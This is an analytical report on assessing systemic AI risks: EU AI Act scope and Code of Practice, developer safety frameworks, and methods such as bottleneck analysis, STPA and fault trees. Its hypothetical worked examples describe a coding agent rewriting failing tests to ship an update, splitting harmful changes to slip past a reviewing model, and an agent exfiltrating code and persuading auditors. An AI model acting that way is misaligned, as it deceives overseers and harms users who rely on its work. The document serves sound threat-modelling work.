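Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 does not count as a general-purpose AI model. Their indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines explain that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. They exclude, for example, models trained specifically for chess or for modelling physical systems. ESM3 produces proteins, which are not language in the ordinary sense, so it fails the test. Yet Annex XIII of the Act lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when it designates a model. Legislators evidently had such models in mind, but the guidelines exclude ESM3 before the question of designation arises.

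The smallest version, which anyone can download, may also fail the compute half of the test. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for this version, trained on 771 billion tokens. By the formula above, a model of that size would use only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations in one pass through those tokens, so it would need some 165 passes to reach their figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would need between two and three, so the figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the smallest version falls below 10²³, and dropping the language requirement would bring in the largest version, which already has safety filters, but not the smallest, which has none.

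Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as having systemic risk.
- The Commission could revise its guidelines, either by removing the language requirement or by adding a test for models that do many tasks within one specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
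- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Commission could try this without new legislation. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 can surpass those in only one field, so its provider could reasonably argue against designation. An amendment would take longer but would suit the problem better, because the concern about ESM3 has little to do with the range of tasks it can perform. Export controls would not restrict people inside the EU, and none of the remedies can recall copies already downloaded.

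An assessment might still cover ESM3 indirectly. The EU's safety rules treat a model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk. A company whose language model can operate a protein-design model such as ESM3 should therefore consider the two together, although the rules would not require ESM3's provider to help.

### How the EU's Code identifies threats

The detailed rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs must search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also assess four specified risks, whatever the search finds.

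The company begins its search by listing what could go wrong. The Code gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, concentration of power and illegal content. The company must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

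It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate. The Code lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning, and ten are propensities (tendencies), such as colluding with other AI systems. The other thirteen are affordances and circumstances, including the number of users and the vulnerability of the surroundings. An assessor who works through the list therefore considers exposure and vulnerability as well as the model.

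After the open search, the company keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the final list may be much narrower than the search. For example, the company might have listed biased hiring. Non-discrimination is one of the Code's own examples, and if many employers used the same model, they could all reject the same person. But older models are biased too, so the company can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires, and drop it.

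The four specified risks do not have to pass this filter:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
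- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These descriptions exclude many smaller harms. A single call in a cloned voice to an accounts clerk would probably not count as harmful manipulation, but such calls made by a model to much of a country's population might.

For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows a lighter procedure for models similar to ones already assessed. For the four specified risks, the company must also define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For the remaining risks, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Each company chooses where its tiers begin, so two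 signatories can assess the same threat against different limits.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and lawyers disagree about what a company gains by it. Hacker and colleagues and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say that signatories are presumed to comply with the Act. Schwab and colleagues reply that the Act gives this presumption only to companies that follow formal harmonised standards, and that none yet exists for general-purpose models. On their reading, a company can cite the Code as evidence that it complied, but the AI Office can still find that it did not.

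### What three developers track

Developers also have their own policies, which apply outside the EU and in some cases predate the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares several of them with the Code. The table covers three: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2 of May 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* 2 of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 of September 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its column describes only the 2025 version. OpenAI was still using its framework when it classified Astra in September 2026.

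| Threat | EU Code | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Specified risk, all four kinds | Two thresholds: helping people with basic technical training, and boosting a moderately resourced state programme | Biological and chemical only: "High" for helping novices make known threats, "Critical" for enabling experts to make dangerous new ones | One threshold, for help to actors with limited resources |
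| Cyberattack | Specified risk | Under study, with no formal threshold | "High" for automating attacks on reasonably protected targets, "Critical" for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | One threshold, for help with high-impact attacks |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | No separate threshold; considered once a model can automate research | Research topics, such as self-replication and evading safeguards, with no thresholds | Exploratory approach, based on reasoning that could undermine human control |
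| Automated AI research | A source of risk | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress | "High" for the equivalent of a skilled assistant for every researcher, "Critical" for fully automated self-improvement | Two thresholds, for accelerating and for automating research |
| Manipulation | Specified risk | None | None | One threshold |
| Discrimination and other rights | Open search only | None | None | None |
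| Changes during 2025 | First published in July | Added the state-programme threshold | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological risk to research topics | Added manipulation |

Within six months, OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list, deciding to deal with persuasion through its other policies, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its own. According to Arab 48, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so all three have agreed to assess manipulation for models on the EU market, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's own 2025 policies had no threshold for it.

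The thresholds are hard to compare even when the categories match. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed because a moving one can hide a gradual rise in risk. Anthropic's highest biological threshold concerns help to a state programme, which already has trained scientists and laboratories. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, and this would not show which company was more cautious.

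### Is the short list too short?

Hacker and colleagues criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights off its list of specified risks. They argue that large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information could do comparable damage to democratic institutions. The Code's open search for other risks could still cover these harms, but they doubt that companies or the AI Office will give them much attention. They also object to the Act's requirement that a systemic risk have a significant effect on the EU market, because discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it affects a market. Environmental damage fits the requirement just as poorly.

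*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar imbalance in how agents are regulated. The Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack, but the Act does little to protect privacy when one agent handles both personal and professional matters. It also does little to ensure that agents decide fairly or that their benefits are widely shared.

Defenders of a short list can reply that companies and regulators will test four risks properly but not twenty. If 15 providers each assess four risks, the AI Office has 60 assessments to check. With a dozen more risks, it would have 240. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. The chairs who oversaw the drafting had wanted 100 staff in the AI Safety unit, and a broader list would have stretched even that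 many.

This is a good argument for limiting the number of risks, but it does not explain the choice of these four. Assessors can test a hiring model for bias quite easily, by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the answers. Loss of control is much harder to test. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions in their sample that called for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and none was in the EU.

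A better defence is that the four specified risks can cause sudden and irreversible harm, while other laws can deal with discrimination. The Act's timetable weakens this defence. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Equality and data-protection laws still apply to these uses, but the Act's own checks will not apply until then.

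Lawmakers can also ban a harmful use directly. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies regardless of how much compute went into the system, so it covers the small image models that fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. It works because legislators can describe the forbidden result precisely, which would be much harder for a gradual loss of trust in the news.

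### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar duties in places without a frontier developer. Their working paper of August 2026 covers nineteen countries and other territories, plus the EU, but not the United States or China. Its data run to 30 July. They read 101 laws, guidelines and strategies and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI, including proposals that legislators had not yet passed.

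Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing risks to a whole sector or society. Only four have binding ones: South Korea has five, Brazil three, and the EU and Australia one each. Only the EU and South Korea apply any of these binding provisions to companies that develop models. Brazil's apply to courts that adopt AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and Australia's applies to suppliers of internet services.

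Many governments assign risk assessment to themselves. Public authorities bear 46% of the risk-assessment duties, and a third of these are in the United Kingdom. None of the authorities' duties applies specifically before a model's release. Fewer than a quarter of all provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority, so a company could find a serious danger and have no duty to tell the government.

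The threats in these provisions differ from the EU's short list:

| Type of risk | Number of provisions |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyberattack | 21 |
| Threats to democracy, or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

One provision can cover several types, so the counts overlap. Fundamental rights appear almost twice as often as loss of control, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to language that lawmakers borrowed from data protection. All five provisions that call for examining loss of control before release are in EU instruments. South Korea's law requires developers to assess their models but names no catastrophic threat. Many jurisdictions outside the EU pay too little attention to catastrophic threats such as loss of control, whereas Hacker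 and colleagues argue that the EU's Code pays too little attention to rights.

Most jurisdictions also lack a rule like the EU's for deciding which models are covered. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it, but fifteen of these rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a capability trigger and let an authority designate models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define the class. Developers in the other jurisdictions may therefore have to guess whether a rule applies to them.

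The counts measure how much has been written, but one strict duty may achieve more than twenty vague ones. The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's own Act, as they acknowledge, so the EU was likely to look the most complete. They excluded defence and national security, and did not study whether anyone obeys the rules.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period. ESM3 dates from 2024, so its provider would probably have extra time to comply even if the Commission brought the model into scope.

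The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities is not public and may be much smaller than 30.

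In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which would require staff who can run the tests as well as review the documentation.

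## How can assessors look for threats that are on no list?

Lawmakers and companies can only list threats that someone has already thought of, so assessors have to search for others. It makes sense to start with a longer list, which at least keeps them from overlooking what other people have found. After that, they need methods that start from the system, from a harm, or from the people and software that are supposed to prevent the harm.

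### What a catalogue can contain

The AI Risk Repository, a free database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. To compile it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for documents that propose a classification of AI risks, then followed citations and asked experts for more. Software that learned from their choices ranked the results, so they screened only 7,945 of the 17,288 records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

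The researchers copied out each risk, word for word where they could, and classified it by cause and by effect. For causes, they recorded whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is on purpose, and whether it happens before or after release. They sorted effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the collection's current size as more than 1,700 risks. In August 2026, the latest update on the initiative's site index was from December 2025.

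The number of entries doesn't show how many distinct threats there are. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 new categories, while another nine in December brought about 200. Some writers evidently divide risks more finely than others. The same name can also refer to different threats. A "privacy" risk can be a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

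Pooling many lists fills some of their gaps. The source documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, but that was enough to put those risks in the catalogue. If each of 74 writers independently had a 5% chance of thinking of a given threat, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 2%. But writers on AI risk read one another, and 93% of these documents appeared after 2020, so they are likely to miss some of the same threats, and any threat they all miss will be missing from the catalogue too.

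Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, tool or category of risk. These rules make sense for a broad classification, but they would exclude even a good paper devoted to sabotage by coding agents. The systematic search has not been repeated since 2024, so newer documents are added only when someone recommends them.

Of the documents added in December 2025, one classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another classifies 135 incidents involving chatbots. Incidents can reveal threats that no writer predicted, but only after someone has suffered harm and reported it. The repository does not record how risks interact, so it may omit a danger that two listed risks create together. Assessors may do better to search for threats before consulting the repository, because reading its 1,700 examples first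 makes it harder to think of others.

### A taxonomy with room at the bottom

Wisakanto and colleagues start by dividing up the system and its surroundings instead of collecting risks. Their taxonomy has five levels, and the top level consists of the four headings of capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. The table follows one branch down. Its last two entries are invented.

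| Level | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | One of the four headings | Capability |
| Group | A major subdivision | Agency |
| Aspect | One characteristic of the system or its surroundings | Persistence of intent |
| Hazard cluster | Related hazards | Goals carried over between tasks |
| Hazard | One specific way to cause harm | An agent spreads a harmful change over many small edits |

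PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has five levels. The upper three are fixed and listed in full, with four categories, ten groups and 61 aspects. The aspects consist of 32 capabilities, five areas of knowledge, six affordances and 18 impact domains. The lower two levels contain only examples, and assessors add their own hazards to them.

Assessors can adapt threats taken from catalogues, incident records, experts, or suggestions from a language model that a person has checked. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods in computer security. The catalogue includes phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. An assessor might adapt that entry to describe an AI system that writes a separate, well-researched message to each victim, and file the new threat under knowledge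 of psychology.

Fixed upper levels make some omissions visible. If a team has written nothing under "ecological thresholds and resilience", a reader can see the blank and ask why, whereas an ordinary list would not show the omission. However, a team can fill a blank with one trivial hazard, so a full table is little evidence of a thorough search.

The taxonomy may also distort how a team spends its time. If a team spent an hour on each aspect, more than half its time would go to capabilities and about a tenth to affordances. Yet an attack like the one on the office assistant's document store depends on what the system is connected to. The case for the upper levels is theoretical, and a serious threat that fitted none of the 61 aspects would be evidence against them.

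### Raising one aspect at a time

A hypothetical company sells accounting software to 40,000 small firms. Its AI coding agent fixes bugs, runs tests and publishes updates that customers' computers install automatically. A second model reviews each change, and an engineer on duty can stop a release.

To find hazards in such a system, Wisakanto and colleagues propose bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor treats one aspect as if it were the only thing holding a harm back:

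1. Choose an aspect, such as persistence of intent, the ability to keep pursuing a goal over time.
2. Hold every other aspect at its present level.
3. Raise the chosen aspect to the highest level it could plausibly reach in this system, allowing for the ways people might use or reconfigure it.
4. Work out which harms would then become possible.
5. Find the lowest level at which each harm becomes possible.

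Suppose the coding agent forgets everything at the end of each task. If it could instead pursue a goal for months, it could spread a harmful change over thirty small edits, each of which would look innocent to the reviewing model. Any memory that outlasts a single review would be enough for this, so the team should reassess the agent if the company ever gives it a file for notes.

The same steps work for an affordance. The agent now publishes once a week. If it published every ten minutes, the engineer could not read the changes before customers installed them, even though the agent was no more capable than before.

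Assessors can also imagine that an impact domain has become more vulnerable. For example, if the tax office began to accept returns straight from accounting software, without anyone's signature, a mistake that accountants used to catch would produce 40,000 wrong returns.

The method depends on what a team considers plausible. A more basic limit is that it raises only one aspect at a time, so it can miss harms that require improvement in more than one. Suppose a harm requires level 3 in two aspects, and the system is at level 2 in both. Raising either to its maximum leaves the other at level 2, so the assessor doesn't find the harm, although a small improvement in both would make it possible. New models often improve in many respects at once, so assessors could realistically miss a threat this way.

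### Why combinations force assessors to sample

Assessors can use interaction analysis to look for threats that are on no list. For each pair of aspects, they consider whether the two together open a new route to harm, make a known harm worse, or change its nature.

The coding agent might learn by seeing which of its changes pass review. If it could learn but not publish, this would at worst waste the reviewers' time. If it could publish but not learn, review would keep catching about the same share of its errors. An agent that does both may learn to write changes that pass review instead of changes that work, and the errors that reach customers will increasingly be ones that review can't detect.

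Some dangers arise only when a system combines three aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to other systems. It could plan a sophisticated attack that would be impossible with only two of the three.

The number of ways to choose *k* aspects from 61 is

C(61, k) = 61! / (k! × (61 − k)!).

The table shows how long one person would take to go through them, at 15 minutes each, working eight hours a day and 220 days a year.

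| Aspects considered together | Combinations | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61 | 2 days |
| Two | 1,830 | 57 days |
| Three | 35,990 | 5 years |
| Four | 521,855 | 74 years |

Most combinations are trivial and would take less than 15 minutes to assess, but a serious one could take a week. A team could consider only triples of one capability, one area of knowledge and one affordance. That leaves 960 triples, or about 30 days' work, but it excludes all dangers that arise from two capabilities and an affordance, such as those posed by an agent that plans well and can detect when someone is testing it.

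An assessor therefore has to sample. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest prioritising the pathways that look most severe, based on the literature and prominent threat models. For combinations of three or more aspects, they prefer to start from known and newly suggested threats instead of working through the grid. This is practical, but it directs assessors towards familiar dangers among the combinations where unfamiliar ones are most likely to remain.

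A team can partly correct for this by drawing some combinations at random. Random draws are better for estimating how many threats remain than for finding a particular one, since 500 draws would include a given triple only 1.4 per cent of the time. As with 100 failed attempts at a task, even if the team would recognise a serious threat, finding none in 100 random triples is consistent with about 3 per cent of all triples being serious. That would be more than 1,000 of the 35,990.

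### Tracing forwards and backwards

After identifying a combination of aspects, the assessor still has to work out how it could lead to harm. They can trace forwards from something the system can do or backwards from a possible harm. To trace forwards, suppose the coding agent can edit its own tests, a manager has told it to release a delayed update by Friday, and one test keeps failing.

1. The agent rewrites the test so that it passes.
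2. The reviewing model sees a tidy change to a test file and approves it.
3. The agent publishes the update, and customers' computers install it overnight.
4. The update miscalculates the tax on refunds.
5. All 40,000 firms make the same mistake in the same quarter, and many of them face penalties.

At each step, the assessor also considers what else could happen, and each alternative becomes a branch of an event tree. For example, the reviewing model might reject the change, and the agent might then split it into smaller changes.

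Wisakanto and colleagues extend the chain into society with "propagation operators", mechanisms by which a harm grows or changes as it spreads. Correlation means that many places fail in the same way, as the 40,000 firms do in step 5. If the operator were accrual instead, small harms would add up. For example, the update might overcharge each customer a few pence per invoice for years. With entrainment, people come to rely on the system, so accountants might stop checking its figures and the next error would last longer.

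Tracing backwards starts from a harm. Suppose criminals empty the bank accounts of the company's customers. They would need the customers' payment details, which they could get by attacking the firms one by one or by hiding code in an update. To use an update, they would have to get the code written and also get it past the checks. A bribed employee, an intruder with an employee's password, or the agent could write it. The agent might do so because someone hid instructions in a bug report, or because it added a free software library that the criminals controlled. Each "or" and each "and also" in this reasoning becomes a branch in a fault tree.

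When the team searched forward from the agent's ability to edit tests, it found a possible accident with no attacker. The backward search led it to the public form for reporting bugs, which it had no reason to consider when searching forward. In both routes, the agent publishes an update that no person has read, so a safeguard at that step would interrupt both.

Searching from both ends also saves work. If every step has three possible continuations, a six-step pathway has 729 endings. Searching three steps from each end produces only 27 partial pathways in each direction, though the assessor must then work out which of them join up. Wisakanto and colleagues use backward tracing to check how complete the forward analysis is. If a known harm traces back to a capability that nobody had examined, the forward search was too narrow. Both searches will still miss a harm that nobody has imagined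 if it comes from a capability that nobody has noticed.

### Looking for failures of control

Both kinds of tracing follow a chain of events. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation, rail and other high-hazard industries, focuses instead on the people and software that are supposed to keep a system within safe limits. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages, which are easy to follow with the coding agent as an example.

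The analyst starts by listing losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. Here, customers might lose money, their data might leak, or the company might be unable to deliver urgent fixes. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than usual, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, customers' computers might be running an update that nobody has checked. The analyst restates this hazard as a safety constraint, which is that customers' computers must not run an unchecked update.

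Assessors next draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. Managers give the agent tasks, the agent changes the code, the reviewing model accepts or rejects the changes, and the engineer can stop a release. Test results and error reports are the information that comes back.

In the third stage, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for three commands in the invented company.

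| Command | Not given | Given, but harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent publishes an update | A security fix never goes out | The update corrupts tax records | It goes out before another update that it depends on | The rollout stops halfway, leaving two incompatible versions |
| Engineer stops a release | Corrupted records keep spreading | A stop blocks an urgent fix | The stop comes after most customers have installed the update | The freeze lasts so long that other fixes pile up |
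| Release software lets the agent publish | The agent can't withdraw a faulty update | The agent gets permission for a task that doesn't need it | Permission comes before the review ends | Permission remains after the task is over |

In the last stage, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the engineer might stop a bad release too late because the engineer's screen counts failed installations, and every installation succeeded. The engineer might also believe that an update which passes its tests must calculate correctly, which was true until the agent gained permission to edit the tests. The engineer may also have to wake a manager before stopping anything. Nothing has broken in this example, but the analyst can still recommend a better screen, a ban on editing tests, and authority for the engineer to act alone.

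The diagram keeps the work manageable. With 25 commands there are 100 cells to fill, compared with 35,990 triples of aspects. But the results depend on what the analyst draws. If the diagram leaves out the members of the public who file bug reports, the four stages may not add them.

### What one application of STPA showed

Mylius notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe a systematic way of identifying hazards. To see what STPA could add, he applied it to a language-model agent that does research at an AI company and might try to send confidential code out of the company. He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case.

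Mylius found technical, human, organisational and operational causes. Software meant to erase the agent's memory between tasks might fail without anyone noticing. Staff who detect an attempted theft might lack the authority to shut the agent down while managers want the research finished. The agent might also persuade a human auditor to pass suspicious work, if the auditor is open to persuasion and the agent has a way to reach them. Mylius concludes that unstructured analysis may miss causes like these, which depend on how people, rules and software interact and can arise even when each part works as designed.

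This demonstration covers a small part of the problem. Mylius followed up one of six losses and one of 18 hazards. He chose four unsafe actions to show a range of causes, without claiming that they were the most important. The sketch he used for comparison was not meant to be exhaustive, so its omissions are weak evidence that a competent workshop would have missed the same things. He accepts that other systematic methods might also have found them. He took the threat and the list of hazards from earlier threat modelling, so his analysis shows that STPA can reveal new causes of a harm that someone has already named, but it does not show that STPA can find new harms.

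Mylius also cites a trial at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a useful result for modest effort, and real incidents are a better test of the method than a sketch. However, the trial did not concern general-purpose AI, and it is easier to connect a defect to an incident once the incident has happened.

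### Agreement and overlap as measures of coverage

Although a team can't measure its coverage directly, it can collect indirect evidence, beginning with whether separate teams agree.

Agreement rates between reviewers are easy to misread. Two reviewers for the AI Risk Repository independently screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. But in a search where almost every article is irrelevant, two people who each accepted 5% of articles at random would also agree about 90% of the time. The 91% figure also measures only agreement on which documents to include. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outside users would sort new risks into the same categories, and they recommend such a test.

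Even perfect agreement on categories would not show that two teams find the same threats. To learn that, an organisation could give both teams the same documents and keep their lists apart until both have finished. Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If one team finds *a* threats, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

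N ≈ (a × b) / m.

Suppose one team finds 40 threats and another finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50. The estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20), so about ten would remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Neither is likely. Suppose there are 100 threats, 50 well known and 50 obscure, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each well-known threat but only a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 45 threats, and 32 or 33 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 62. Together the teams have found 57 or 58, so they would think they had found more than 90 per cent of the threats, when they had found less than 60 per cent.

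The error is falsely reassuring, and it grows when both teams have read the same catalogue. It should shrink if the teams use different methods, such as STPA and bottleneck analysis. Little overlap between their lists is more informative than a lot because, if the listed threats are real, it shows that at least one team missed many of them.

### Later incidents and planted hazards

An assessor can also wait to see what goes wrong and check whether it was on the list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker of reported incidents, classified by domain of risk, makes this easier. But the match has to be specific, because almost any break-in would fit under the repository's subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". A fair test would compare incidents with the scenarios a team wrote down beforehand, including the route to the harm. It would still miss unreported incidents and disasters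 that have not yet happened.

The company could get an answer sooner by planting hazards. It could build a copy of its release process, hide ten known weaknesses in it, and count how many an assessment team finds. If the team finds eight, its estimated success rate is 80 per cent, but with only ten weaknesses the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. The result also applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, which someone had already thought of.

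The search behind the AI Risk Repository shows how an item known in advance can reveal a flaw in a search. Before they began, the reviewers chose four key papers that a good search should find. They planned to stop once they had found all four and met several other conditions, including a run of 50 irrelevant records. They met the other conditions, but one of the four papers had not appeared, and the ranking software had placed it several thousand records further down. When the reviewers switched to a different ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. If they had not known of that paper in advance, they would have had no reason to doubt the original ranking.

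### Scenarios written by language models

Planted hazards would also be a good way to test how well language models identify threats. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using models to suggest scenarios, as long as people select from the results. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes this more practical, because it divides the analysis into small tasks and leaves a record that someone can check. For example, a model could fill in the four columns of an STPA table for every command. He also cites 2025 work by Graydon and Lehman, which concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until research shows that it is valid.

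A model can save assessors time without finding threats that people miss. A model that has learned from published catalogues may repeat them in new words, so a long list of plausible scenarios is not evidence of wider coverage. In a useful trial, the model and a team of experts would each write scenarios from the same description of a system with planted weaknesses. Other experts would then judge all the scenarios without knowing which came from the model.

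The trial should also count the time experts spend checking scenarios. If a model writes 500 scenarios and an expert needs ten minutes to check each, the checking takes about 83 hours. If three of the scenarios are serious and new, that is about 28 hours of expert time for each one. The company can compare this with what its own experts find when they spend 83 hours searching.

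## How can very different risks be estimated on one scale?

A search for possible risks may leave an assessor with a hundred scenarios that have little in common, such as a wave of wrong tax returns, an attack on a power grid and a slow loss of trust in the news. To decide which matter most, the assessor needs a likelihood and a severity for each, in comparable units. Hardly any of these events has enough past cases to show how often it happens, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate each step of a scenario separately and combine the results.

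### Multiplying the steps

In an invented case, a team wants to know how likely it is that criminals will use a new model to shut down a country's card payments within a year, at a cost of $10 billion. The team puts the chance that the model has the necessary hacking ability at 50 per cent. If it does, the team sees a 2 per cent chance that a criminal group will get past the safeguards and attack with the model's help. If a group attacks, there is a 10 per cent chance that payments stop for long enough to cost $10 billion. The chance of the whole scenario is

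P(harm) = P(ability) × P(attack | ability) × P(harm | attack) = 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. The vertical bar means "given that", so the 2 per cent applies only if the model has the ability.

This condition is easy to forget. If the team asks security experts only how likely an attack with the model is, the experts may answer 1 per cent, because they have already allowed for the possibility that the model isn't good enough. The team would then count that doubt twice and get 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005, half the right figure.

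Treating steps as independent can cause a larger error, as with the reactor pumps that share a power supply. Suppose a payment network has two checks, each of which stops 90 per cent of intruders. If the checks were independent, 1 per cent of intruders would pass both. But the intruders who pass one check are more skilled than average, and if half of them also pass the other, 5 per cent get through.

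Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, account for dependence between the steps of an attack by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker has an AI system of a stated ability. They specify the system's ability because a strong model may help with several steps at once. If an attacker can try two independent methods and needs only one to work, the chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of tricking someone into revealing a password and a 20 per cent chance of guessing one has a 44 per cent chance of getting in.

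The number of steps also affects the estimate. If each of ten steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is about 90 per cent. If a cautious expert enters 90 per cent for each step instead, the overall chance falls to about 35 per cent. Experts who are reluctant to call any step nearly certain will therefore make long pathways look safer than they are.

### From a test rate to a yearly probability

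An assessor who uses a test result as evidence for a step usually has to convert it first. If testers get past a safeguard in 30 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The safeguard is therefore hardly an obstacle to a persistent attacker, although a reader might take "30 per cent" to mean that it usually works. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the safeguard always allows three kinds of request in ten and always blocks the others, repeating a blocked request will never work, but an attacker who varies the request will soon succeed. The assessor therefore needs to know why attempts failed as well as how many did.

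To turn either 30 per cent or 97 per cent into a yearly risk, the assessor still has to estimate how many people will try and how often someone who gets an answer can do harm with it. In the payments case, the 1 in 1,000 was the chance of the harm in a year. If it had been the chance for each attack, and criminals made 1,000 independent attacks a year, the yearly chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent.

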